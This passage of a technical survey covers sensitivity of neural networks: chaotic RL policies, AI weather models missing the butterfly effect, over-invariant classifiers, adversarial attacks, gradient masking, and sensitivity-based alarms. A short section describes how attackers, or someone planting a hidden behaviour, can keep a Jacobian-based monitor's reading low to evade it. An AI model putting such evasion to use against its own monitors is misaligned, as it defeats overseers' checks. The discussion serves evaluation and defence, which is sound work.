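Changes in the exponent did not match changes in performance under sensor noise. The standing walker's exponent fell most, but its reward under noise hardly changed, while the swing-up policy performed better under noise even though its exponent rose. An exponent measures how one tiny perturbation grows or shrinks, whereas the noise was large and arrived at every step, so there is no strong reason to expect the exponent to track performance under noise.

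### Rewards that leave motion free

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) attribute the chaos to the reward. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. Training therefore does not reward the policy for correcting a difference in, for example, how an arm swings, and such a difference can grow until it affects everything else.

Their follow-up method fine-tunes a finished policy on a new reward. It runs the policy from 128 starting states, keeps the highest-scoring run, and then rewards the policy for staying close to that run in every observed dimension and moving along it. For the walking humanoid trained with SAC, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003. A difference of 10⁻⁴ would grow to 1 in about 48 steps at the old rate, but to only about 0.003 after 1,000 steps at the new one.

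Young and Pugeault describe the improvement as roughly tenfold for both SAC and PPO, another standard algorithm. Their figures support this for SAC but not for PPO, where the largest reduction was about threefold and the exponent rose slightly for the walker's walking task. The reported 9% average gain in reward for SAC humanoids comes mostly from the running task, where results varied widely between training runs. Rewards for standing and walking rose by about 2% each.

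The researchers acknowledge that a policy trained to follow one recorded run may recover poorly from starting states far from it, a drawback of the method that exponents don't measure.

### Is chaotic motion a fault?

A chaotic policy can still perform well. The standard Dreamer V3 policy scored 979 out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, even though its exponent was positive. The pole never settled, but it stayed within a region where every position earned a high reward. That is enough for someone who only needs the pole to stay up, but not for someone who must know its exact angle 500 steps ahead, such as the designer of a second machine that works in the same space.

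Young (2026), in *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, takes the stricter view that without guaranteed predictability even high-performing policies are unsuitable for real use. By contrast, de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, argue that changing the training objective is often unnecessary. They prove that in deterministic tasks with a target set of states, a nearly optimal policy for the ordinary objective brings the system into a bounded neighbourhood of the target. This neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as first the network's error goes to zero and then the objective's weight on later rewards approaches its weight on earlier ones.

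Both positions can hold for the same policy. A system can converge to a neighbourhood and still move chaotically inside it, as Dreamer V3's pole did. Young's requirement seems too strong for tasks in which every state in that neighbourhood is acceptable.

Chaos becomes a fault when nearby starts lead to outcomes of very different value. In one SAC policy for the walker's walking task, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs separate after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed widely. Some humanoids fell over. Young and Pugeault also computed a Lyapunov exponent for the reward, but its sign does not show how much the reward varies, since a reward that varies chaotically between 0.97 and 0.99 also has a positive exponent. The lowest total reward over many slightly different starts would be more useful.

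A policy can also have a low exponent and perform badly, since a robot that falls down at once and lies still is very predictable. The PPO humanoids had exponents of only about 0.01 before fine-tuning, but scored less than 9% of the maximum.

When a task requires convergence, a proof is better evidence than a measured exponent. Long et al. (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, certified the stability of trained policies on standard control benchmarks. A Lyapunov function works like stored energy. If it keeps falling along every run from some set of starting states, all those runs must approach the target.

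### Forecasters that feed on their own output

Some feedback loops should be chaotic. A network that forecasts a chaotic system step by step takes each prediction as its next input, so there is no separate environment and the loop matrix is just J. If small errors never grew in this loop, the network would be misrepresenting the system. Their growth rate should be compared with the rate at which small differences grow in the real system.

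Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, applied this standard to 29 forecasters of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a common test case for chaos in space and time. The state had 1,024 numbers, and each step covered 0.001 units of time in nearly all the models. Two of the networks predicted the next state directly. The other 27 predicted a rate of change, which a standard numerical method then used to advance the state. For these,

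J = I + Δt K,

where Δt is the time step and K is the Jacobian of the predicted rate. The structure resembles that of a transformer block, with an identity path plus a correction.

The largest eigenvalues of the direct forecasters were 1.049 and 1.062. Because there are 1,000 steps in each unit of time, even these small excesses over 1 give growth rates of 48 and 60 per unit. The real system's Lyapunov exponent is of order 0.1. None of the other 27 models had a rate above 0.34.

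Growth is only half of the problem, because every step also adds a new error. If each new error has size ε and each step multiplies the old error by a, the total after k steps is

ε(a^k − 1)/(a − 1).

After 100 steps this is 101ε for a = 1.0002, a typical value for the 27 models, and about 2,500ε for a = 1.049. The direct forecasts became unrelated to the truth within tens to hundreds of steps, after which their errors stopped growing. But a largest eigenvalue close to 1 did not guarantee an accurate long forecast. One model with a largest eigenvalue of 1.0002 added larger errors at each step, and its forecast was useless by about step 10,000.

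The evidence that the eigenvalue predicts error growth is weaker than it looks. With Δt = 0.001, the eigenvalues of I + ΔtK lie close to 1 for any K of moderate size, even if the network has learned the wrong equation. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the small excess above 1 roughly matches the value for the linear part of the true equation. Their formula also predicted errors well after ten steps, but this mainly confirms that errors add up, since at a = 1.0002 the formula gives a total of 10.009ε, compared with 10ε without amplification.

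The shortcut for large systems is unsuitable for detecting instability. It estimates the largest eigenvalue of J by the average of all of them, which is easy to compute from the trace. If one of 1,024 eigenvalues is 1.05 and the rest are 1, the average is 1.00005, so the shortcut misses the unstable direction almost completely.

Ainslie and colleagues also added a training penalty on J times the one-step error. In one rate-based design, errors then grew as the number of steps to the power 0.916 instead of 0.956, or about 17% less growth over 100 steps. The largest eigenvalue hardly changed, so the penalty seems to have worked by changing how J acts on the errors the model makes.

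The rate-based forecasters are stable partly because they did not fully learn the equation and barely respond to the shortest waves. The true equation damps these waves so strongly that, with the exact K and the simplest numerical method, each step would multiply them by about −1,000 and the forecast would blow up at once. The trained networks' rates respond to changes in the state about a million times more weakly than the true equation's rates.

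## When a model is not sensitive enough

A model can also be flawed because it responds too little to changes in its input. In a model of a chaotic system, small errors should grow about as fast as they do in the real system, and an image classifier should change its answer when the content of the image changes. Some AI weather models and some classifiers built to resist attacks fail these tests, although they score very well on the usual measures.

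### Ordinary chaos and the butterfly effect

In ordinary chaos, small errors grow at the same exponential rate whatever their size. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) gives a doubling time of about a day for errors the size of those in current weather forecasts. If that rate held for errors of every size, each tenfold improvement in measuring today's weather would extend a forecast by 3.3 days, without limit.

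In the strict sense, the *butterfly effect* means that smaller initial errors grow faster, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. If the first tenfold improvement adds 3 days, the second adds 1.5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all of them together add no more than 6 days.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere has such a limit, because it contains motions of many sizes and errors in the small ones spread quickly to the large ones. In detailed simulations, a tiny error first rearranges the storm clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The error then spreads to larger and larger weather systems, until even the largest are unpredictable after about two weeks. Lorenz's better-known system of three equations is chaotic but does not have this limit, because it lacks this range of scales.

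The strict butterfly effect complicates the earlier test for chaos, which requires the growth rate to stay the same as the starting difference shrinks. In the atmosphere, smaller differences grow faster, until they are so small that the fastest motions set the rate. Rounding noise produces the same pattern, so faster growth from smaller errors does not by itself show that a model has a butterfly effect.

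### Weather models without the effect

Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state a fixed time later. Repeating this step gives longer forecasts. Huawei trained the model on ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They ran five forecasts with each model from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 and measured how quickly the winds in the five forecasts diverged. The initial differences matched the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere in one experiment and were a thousand times smaller in another.

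When the initial differences were large, the two models' forecasts diverged at similar rates. When they were small, ICON's forecasts diverged extremely fast for the first few hours, while Pangu-Weather's diverged about as slowly as they had with large differences. After three days, the variance in wind among Pangu-Weather's forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than among ICON's, so the differences in wind speed were about 300 times too small. This problem could not be detected from ordinary accuracy, because the typical wind error after three days was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every experiment.

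The 2026 study extended the comparison to six AI models with very different designs, and none reproduced the effect. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no rapid early growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM did show some, but it came from numerical noise and was spread evenly over the map instead of appearing where rain was falling. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, this growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, where these models calculate at lower precision.

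The noise made some models appear to have a limit to predictability. ICON's forecasts reached the study's threshold for excessive spread within 12 to 13 days, however small the initial difference. GraphCast appeared to have a similar limit, but it was about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 on an ordinary one, so it can't be a property of the weather.

### The role of coarse data

Selz and Craig attribute the missing effect to the training data. Every state in a reanalysis differs from the true atmosphere by the full current uncertainty, so a network can learn from it how large errors grow, but not how tiny ones do. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause, *coarse-graining*, which leaves small or fast motions, or whole variables, out of the data.

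They studied three systems: ERA5, a simplified global climate model called PlaSim, and Lorenz 96, an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The PlaSim and Lorenz 96 data come from simulations and contain no observation errors. Networks trained on coarse versions of these data still lacked the effect, so observation errors cannot be the whole explanation.

Lorenz 96 allowed the cleanest test because the researchers could choose which variables to leave out. They trained networks of identical design on either the slow variables alone or all the variables, with time steps 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the simulation's. The table shows how fast tiny errors grew in the slow variables. The doubling times use the convention that one unit of time in Lorenz 96 corresponds to about five days of weather.

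| System | Training variables | Time step | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | – | 1 | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network | All | 1 | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network | Slow only | 1 | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network | Slow only | 10 | 2.81 | 30 hours |

The networks trained on complete data also showed faster error growth when the initial error was smaller. All the networks minimized the same squared error, so this result is good evidence against another common explanation, that the training loss removes the effect by rewarding averaged, blurry forecasts.

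Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real weather forecasts. Huawei released four Pangu-Weather networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days and those from the one-hour network for only 2.0 days, by a standard measure of how well the large-scale pressure pattern matches reality. The 24-hour network showed no butterfly effect. In the one-hour network, small errors grew fast, starting at the smallest scales, and smaller errors grew faster.

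The researchers call this growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect. The growth did not consistently start where rain was falling. The one-hour network also behaved unphysically near the poles, which they excluded from the main averages, and it produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. In the Lorenz 96 experiments, shortening the time step without adding the fast variables hardly changed the growth rate. ERA5 likewise leaves out most small-scale motion, so some of the one-hour network's rapid growth may simply be instability.

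The experiments also do not establish that realistic sensitivity made the forecasts worse. The one-hour network takes 24 steps to forecast a day, and each step adds a new error. In Lorenz 96, the network trained on complete data forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the coarsest network. But after a single step, its error in those variables was already nearly seven times that of the slow-only network with the same time step, even though its input contained everything needed to predict them exactly. High sensitivity amplifies such errors but does not create them, since the true equations are just as sensitive and still give an exact forecast when the starting state is exact.

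### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a second sign of low sensitivity by training networks to run the weather backwards in time. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time passes, so those differences grow rapidly in reverse. In Lorenz's three-equation system, errors grow 16 times as fast backwards as forwards.

A network trained on ERA5 with a 24-hour step predicted past weather skilfully up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for its forward counterpart. Small errors grew at nearly the same rate in both directions. In Lorenz 96, by contrast, backward forecasts from networks trained on complete data blew up, as they do with the true equations.

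### Fault or useful feature?

Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider the missing effect useful for ordinary forecasts. They argue that a network trained on coarse data learns how small motions affect large ones on average, without reproducing the rapid growth of small-scale errors.

The logistic map at r = 4 shows why the best forecast can be less sensitive than the system. If we know the starting value only to within 0.001, the error spreads over the whole range within 20 steps. The 20-step forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then the long-run average, 0.5, whatever the starting value. Its gain of 0 is correct for the forecast but does not describe the true 20-step map, which typically has a gain of around a million.

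Low sensitivity probably does little harm to everyday weather forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate error growth only if initial uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its present level. They mention possible exceptions, such as severe storms over North America and tropical cyclones that move into the middle latitudes.

Too little sensitivity is a serious fault in a model used to study how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because it would make the weather seem predictable without limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also worry about climate models trained on coarse data and about forecasts for several weeks ahead, where the spread between forecasts has to represent the real uncertainty.

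### Damped noise and growing directions

Pangu-Weather does not damp every small change. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, searched for the changes that its 24-hour network amplifies most. Their method needs only forward runs of the model:

1. Add random noise to the initial state and run the model for 24 hours.
2. Subtract the forecast that started without noise.
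3. Remove the parts of this difference that lie along earlier perturbations, rescale the rest, and use it as the next perturbation.
4. After enough rounds, compute the singular value decomposition of a small matrix that describes how the model acts on the collected directions.

Each daily search over three months used 8 noise patterns and 12 rounds, which gave 96 directions. Random noise shrank sharply in the first 24 hours and took about four days to regain its original size. Perturbations along the leading singular directions grew from the start.

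A tester who tried only random noise would therefore have concluded that small changes die out in the model, because random perturbations typically grow less than worst-case ones. The model's largest gain may be higher than this search found, because the search covered only 96 directions in the state that Winkler and Denhard perturbed, which has about 13 million variables. Restricting a matrix to fewer directions can lower its largest singular value but never raise it.

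### What gradients show about forecast errors

Backpropagation through a weather model shows how to change the initial state to reduce the error of a forecast whose outcome is already known. In earlier work with GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim used this to cut ten-day forecast errors by 86% on average and to extend skilful forecasts to about 30 days. They took these results as evidence that the atmosphere might be predictable for much longer than two weeks. But the same corrected initial states reduced Pangu-Weather's errors by at most 21%, so the corrections might have been compensating for faults in GraphCast.

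Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this on 36 dates. Correcting only the initial state reduced GraphCast's forecast loss by 79%. Fitting a small correction to the model's weights for each date instead reduced it by 76%, and doing both reduced it by 80%. We therefore cannot tell from the gradients alone whether an error came from the initial state or from the model.

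A second model helped to separate them. Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the initial state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and otherwise adjusted only GraphCast's weights. With this rule, the corrected initial states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 79% and 14% without it. Errors that both models share could still affect the corrected initial states, since both models learned from ERA5.

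Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain how to interpret the 30-day result, because the corrections may be overfitted to individual forecasts. Low sensitivity is another reason for doubt, because a model in which tiny errors grow too slowly cannot be used to find a limit that depends on their rapid growth. GraphCast's damping also affected the corrections directly. Small-scale noise in the initial state fades so quickly that it hardly affects the forecast error, so the researchers had to add a penalty to keep such noise out of the corrections.

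### Classifiers that ignore meaningful changes

A classifier is *excessively invariant* if its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how extreme this can be in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can be run backwards from its last layer to recover the exact input. That layer contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the scores of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same scores as the first. An attack on a standard network, ResNet-152, produced similar images with approximately matching scores.

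Some insensitivity is unavoidable. A network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores must have zero gain in at least 149,528 mutually perpendicular directions at every input. This insensitivity is a fault only if moving along some of those directions changes what the image shows, so counting them does not reveal a fault.

Jacobsen and colleagues attributed excessive invariance partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, this loss does not push the network to use the others. They proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that the main network computes but does not use for classification, while training the main network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the label into the scores that the main network does use.

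Training a model to resist small perturbations can make it even less sensitive to meaningful changes in its input. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on a classifier of handwritten digits. A formal certificate guaranteed that, for 87% of test images, the classifier would keep its correct answer if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. The classifier's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand.

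The certificate guaranteed these failures. People read a different digit in 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so a classifier that never changed its answer would have agreed with them on about 63% of the first set and 12% of the second. The certified limit was too large. At a limit of 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so no classifier could keep the right answer for two different digits.

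A smaller limit does not solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise of the same Euclidean size to the original photograph, and the bird was still easy to recognize. A classifier certified against all changes of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one certified only against smaller changes might still misclassify the noisy photograph.

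An ideal distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had the distance and one labelled example of each class could correctly label any new image by finding its nearest example.

### Choosing a reference

A gain can be judged too high or too low only by comparing it with the correct value. In Lorenz 96, the correct gain is 22 and the coarse networks' gain is 3, but someone who did not know the true growth rate would find 22 more alarming.

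The reference for a model of a physical system is how errors of several sizes grow in the system itself. Several sizes are needed because Pangu-Weather passed with large errors and failed with small ones. Measuring this growth directly in the atmosphere would require a second, almost identical Earth, so the reference has to come from simulations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a simulation does not prove an AI model wrong, while Selz and Craig consider the physics-based models more reliable on this question. ICON showed the effect at every grid spacing from 2.5 to 80 kilometres, which is a good reason to side with Selz and Craig.

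For a classifier, the reference is a person's judgement of which changes should matter. A tester can collect pairs of inputs that people label the same and pairs they label differently, then measure the change in output for each group. A large change in the first group indicates too much sensitivity, and a small change in the second indicates too little. The tester should run the classifier on both inputs of each pair instead of relying on derivatives, because gradient masking can make derivatives close to zero even when a slightly larger change would alter the answer.

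## Sensitivity as a warning of attacks and errors

A monitor could measure the Jacobian on every input and flag unusually high readings as likely attacks or mistakes. The case for such an alarm rests on four premises:

1. Failures happen where the gain is high.
2. The Jacobian that the monitor measures reveals that gain.
3. Normal inputs give lower readings.
4. All of this stays true for new kinds of input, and when someone is trying to defeat the alarm.

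If the first or second premise is false, the alarm misses failures. If the third is false, it floods its operators with false alarms.

### How a small change crosses a boundary

How easily a label flips depends on the gap between the top two scores as well as on the gain. Let g be that gap and ∇g its gradient, the list of the gap's derivatives with respect to each input. To first order, the shortest change that closes the gap has length

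g/‖∇g‖.

An alarm that reads the gain and ignores the gap will therefore flag some safe inputs and pass some fragile ones.

An attack can change the label without visibly changing the image because many tiny effects add up. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the gap between the top two scores is 3, and the derivative of that gap with respect to each pixel is 0.1 in size. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that shrinks the gap. If each pixel moves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap shrinks by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92 and the label flips. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the gap typically moves by only 0.14.

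### Training with a Jacobian penalty

If high gain makes these attacks possible, training a network to have lower gain should make them harder. Hoffman and colleagues tested this in 2019 by adding a penalty to the training loss equal to 0.005 times the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Training took 1.3 to 2 times as long. They compared this penalty with two common ways to prevent overfitting: penalizing large weights and switching off random units during training (dropout).

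The experiments used some networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and others trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The digit networks all had between 98.6% and 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, and were also tested on USPS, a different collection of digits.

| Training | Norm, MNIST | Accuracy, USPS | Norm, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
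| Plain | 32.9 | 80.4% | 115.1 | 76.8% |
| Weight penalty | 4.6 | 83.3% | 29.4 | 77.8% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 81.9% | 184.2 | 80.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 81.3% | 4.0 | 75.4% |
| All three | 1.2 | 85.7% | 5.2 | 78.6% |

The Jacobian norm predicts ordinary mistakes poorly. On CIFAR-10, dropout gave the highest norm and the highest accuracy, while the Jacobian penalty gave the lowest norm and the lowest accuracy. On USPS, the networks with the weight penalty were more accurate than those with the Jacobian penalty, although their norm was four times as high.

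The evidence for the first premise is stronger for deliberate attacks. The Jacobian penalty made the digit networks harder to fool with projected gradient descent, which repeats the sign attack in small steps, and with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. The penalty also outperformed adversarial training, but this was a weak comparison because the adversarial training used single steps of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the repeated attack could change a pixel by up to 0.125.

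Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a stronger penalty can typically double the distance an attacker needs to move an input, without much loss of accuracy. The baselines differ slightly, but doubling is small compared with the 29-fold fall in the norm on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the penalty also shrinks the gaps between scores, which lowers the norm without moving any boundary. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the penalty helped against attacks but not visibly against random noise.

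Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, found a closer link by measuring the gain with an attack instead of a Jacobian. For networks trained to recognize 101 kinds of food, Kent searched for the perturbation that changed the output most and divided the output change by the perturbation's size. Across models, this ratio had a correlation of −0.911 with accuracy under attack. The correlation is strong partly because very similar attacks produced both numbers. It also shows only that the ratio can rank models, and a system that warns of attacks has to rank inputs.

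### Which Jacobian to penalize

More recently, researchers have disagreed about which derivative matters. *DREG* (2026) penalizes the sum of φ′(z)²‖W‖² over the units of each layer, where φ′ is the slope of a unit's activation function and W is its row of weights. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. In several earlier reports cited by Hoffman and colleagues, layer-wise penalties lowered accuracy on clean data and barely improved robustness. The approach is also doubtful because the gains of separate layers do not reliably predict the gain of the whole network.

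*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) proposes penalizing the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which limits how far a small input change can move any single output score. It argues that controlling each row should work better than controlling the matrix as a whole, because a classifier has far fewer output scores than input pixels.

Reducing the Jacobian to zero is the wrong goal, whichever norm is used to measure it. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) finds that classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse at their task.

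For models that imitate a physical calculation, *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) differentiates the model's error instead of its output. This seems better for an alarm, because a model that responds exactly as strongly as the true system may have a large output gain without its error growing. However, computing the error requires the slow, trusted solver the model was meant to replace.

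### The range of an image model's derivative

The second premise is that the measured Jacobian gives the gain that matters. For images, it accurately predicts the response only to changes far smaller than most attacks make. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the Jacobian's predictions hold in seven trained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector for other software to use. They enlarged changes to 1,000 ImageNet photographs until the response differed from the prediction by more than 10% in squared size or direction.

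They report sizes in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical pixel change of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. In random directions, the median limit was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. Storing a photograph with 8 bits per colour introduces rounding errors of about 0.29 grey levels. One step of the repeated attack that Hoffman and colleagues used changes every pixel by one grey level.

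The limit was even lower in the most sensitive direction, where the Jacobian predicts a response 130 to 220 times as large as in a random direction. In four of the seven encoders, the median limit was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest change tested. Beyond the limit, the response was smaller than predicted, so the spectral norm overstates the effect of a visible change in that direction.

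An alarm could still work with inaccurate predictions if inputs with higher readings responded more strongly to larger changes. Measuring the gain at the size of change that matters would be safer. Kent's ratio stayed fairly stable while the size of the attack varied a thousandfold, probably because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step instead of relying on the Jacobian at the starting point. Recomputing the gradient takes several passes through the model for every input.

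### Gradient masking

A low reading can also be false because of *gradient masking*. The boundary is close, but the gradient is zero, is too noisy or points the wrong way, so methods that follow it do not find the boundary. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), defences that depend on masking target weaknesses in some attacks without eliminating the adversarial examples.

Masking can arise from rounding. Defensive distillation, an early defence, divides a network's scores by a temperature such as 100 during training. To become confident despite the division, the network learns much larger scores, with gaps of perhaps 500. Normal use omits the division, so softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which single precision rounds to zero, and the Jacobian of the probabilities is then zero too. Hoffman and colleagues found that such a network appeared robust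 to attacks in normal use but was fragile when they restored the division by 100.

A monitor that used the probability Jacobian would have reported perfect stability. Using the Jacobian of the scores instead solves this problem, but other forms of masking affect the scores too.

### The CLEVER score

A dispute from 2018 shows how hard masking is to rule out. CLEVER is a score that estimates how far an input is from the nearest change of label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, give the formula as

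min(g/L, R),

where g is the gap between the top score and a rival's, L is the gap's local Lipschitz constant, and R is the radius of the region searched. This is the radius of a local certificate, except that CLEVER replaces the proven upper bound on L with an estimate from gradients at random points near the input. It takes the largest gradient in each of many batches, fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to these maxima, and uses the distribution's upper end as L. The method is fast enough for large ImageNet networks, whereas exact verification could take hours for one input to a network with a few hundred units.

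Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round each pixel to one of 255 levels before it enters an ordinary, vulnerable network. The network works almost as before, but the staircase is flat except at its edges, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

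CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If ramps take up a trillionth of each step, their slope is a trillion, but about 200,000 samples of a 150,528-pixel image have only a 3% chance of landing on even one ramp. Ordinary networks can behave similarly when their units saturate and the computer rounds their gradients to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user cannot tell from a good score whether the network is robust.

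Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for people who know how their own network processes its input. They already used scores instead of probabilities, and sampling many nearby points helps escape small flat regions. For staircase functions, they use the real function in the forward pass but treat it as the identity when computing gradients. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network, and the table gives the average CLEVER score for the runner-up class.

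| Processing of the image | CLEVER score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Colours reduced from 8 bits to 3 | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

The masking no longer raised the score. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.206, so on average the scores also did not overstate robustness, though this may not hold for individual images.

The reply deals with masking that the tester knows about, which Goodfellow had already accepted could be handled, but not with silent failures. Because of the substitution, the score also no longer describes the deployed system. With 3-bit colour, a pixel value of 63 becomes 32 and a value of 64 stays 64, so a change of one grey level can become a jump of 32. No finite Lipschitz constant covers that jump, so the formula gives no guarantee. Goodfellow was right on the narrow point that CLEVER does not provide a lower bound.

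### Do attacked inputs read higher?

The third premise has some support. Novak and colleagues found that trained networks were less sensitive near their training data than further away, so sensitivity may tend to be higher for unfamiliar inputs. But it also peaks along the boundaries between classes, where ordinary borderline images lie.

Storm and colleagues found that sensitivity falls again on the far side of those ridges. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips should therefore produce an image with high sensitivity, but one that goes further may produce an image with normal sensitivity. Kent makes a related objection to earlier proposals for detecting attacked images by their Lyapunov exponents, arguing that an image does not become easier to attack just because someone has already attacked it.

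High Jacobian sensitivity at an input is better evidence that the input is easy to attack than that someone has attacked it. Developers can still use sensitivity to find fragile inputs before they release a model.

### Pressure on the alarm

The fourth premise is the weakest where attackers are involved. An attacker who can compute the reading can search for an input that the model mislabels but that keeps the reading below the alarm's threshold. Because the reading is a function of the input, the attacker can usually differentiate it and use the same tools as before. Weng and colleagues note that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, have partly or completely broken many defences that once looked sound.

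Developers can unintentionally make the Jacobian norm unreliable as a warning if they train a model to keep it low and then use it as the safety test. Training may lower the norm without removing the danger, for example by shrinking every output score. Someone who plants a hidden behaviour could do the same on purpose. A fair test would use attacks designed to evade the warning, and a measure of harm that nobody used in training.

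### Attention spread and wrong answers

Language models make mistakes without any attacker, and two studies from 2026 look for signs of them in Jacobians inside the model. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use the Jacobian of the softmax in each attention head, the unit that decides how much to draw from each earlier token. If p is the head's list of attention weights, the trace of this Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries, is

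1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The trace is 0 when a head attends to a single token, 0.5 when it attends equally to two, and 0.9 when it attends equally to ten. The method, HeadEntropy, averages the trace over tokens and heads, and treats a high average as a sign of a wrong answer. It needs no training and adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so a pattern that would still change easily suggests an answer with little support in the training data. In checkpoints of a small open model, the trace did decrease for the questions whose answers the model was learning. The effect was statistically clear but tiny, about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

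The trace does not measure the gain of the model, or even of the attention head. In the earlier example of the detached Jacobian, an equal split between values of +100 and −100 made the output very sensitive to a shift in attention. If both values were +100, the same shift would not change the output, yet the trace is 0.5 in both cases. A longer text also gives a head more tokens to spread its attention over, so the score may partly reflect text length.

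The tests of HeadEntropy covered trivia, multi-step questions, medical questions, fact checking and mathematics. Its results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table compares HeadEntropy with two simple measures of confidence: token entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and the confidence the model states in words.

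| Model | HeadEntropy | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 | 0.543 |

HeadEntropy clearly beat both confidence measures on the three Qwen models, narrowly beat them on Gemma and was close to guessing on Llama, where token entropy worked well. Llama was the only model that did not write out its reasoning before answering. Ostmeier and colleagues leave open why the results differed between models. Anyone who wanted to use the method on a new model would have to test it on that model first.

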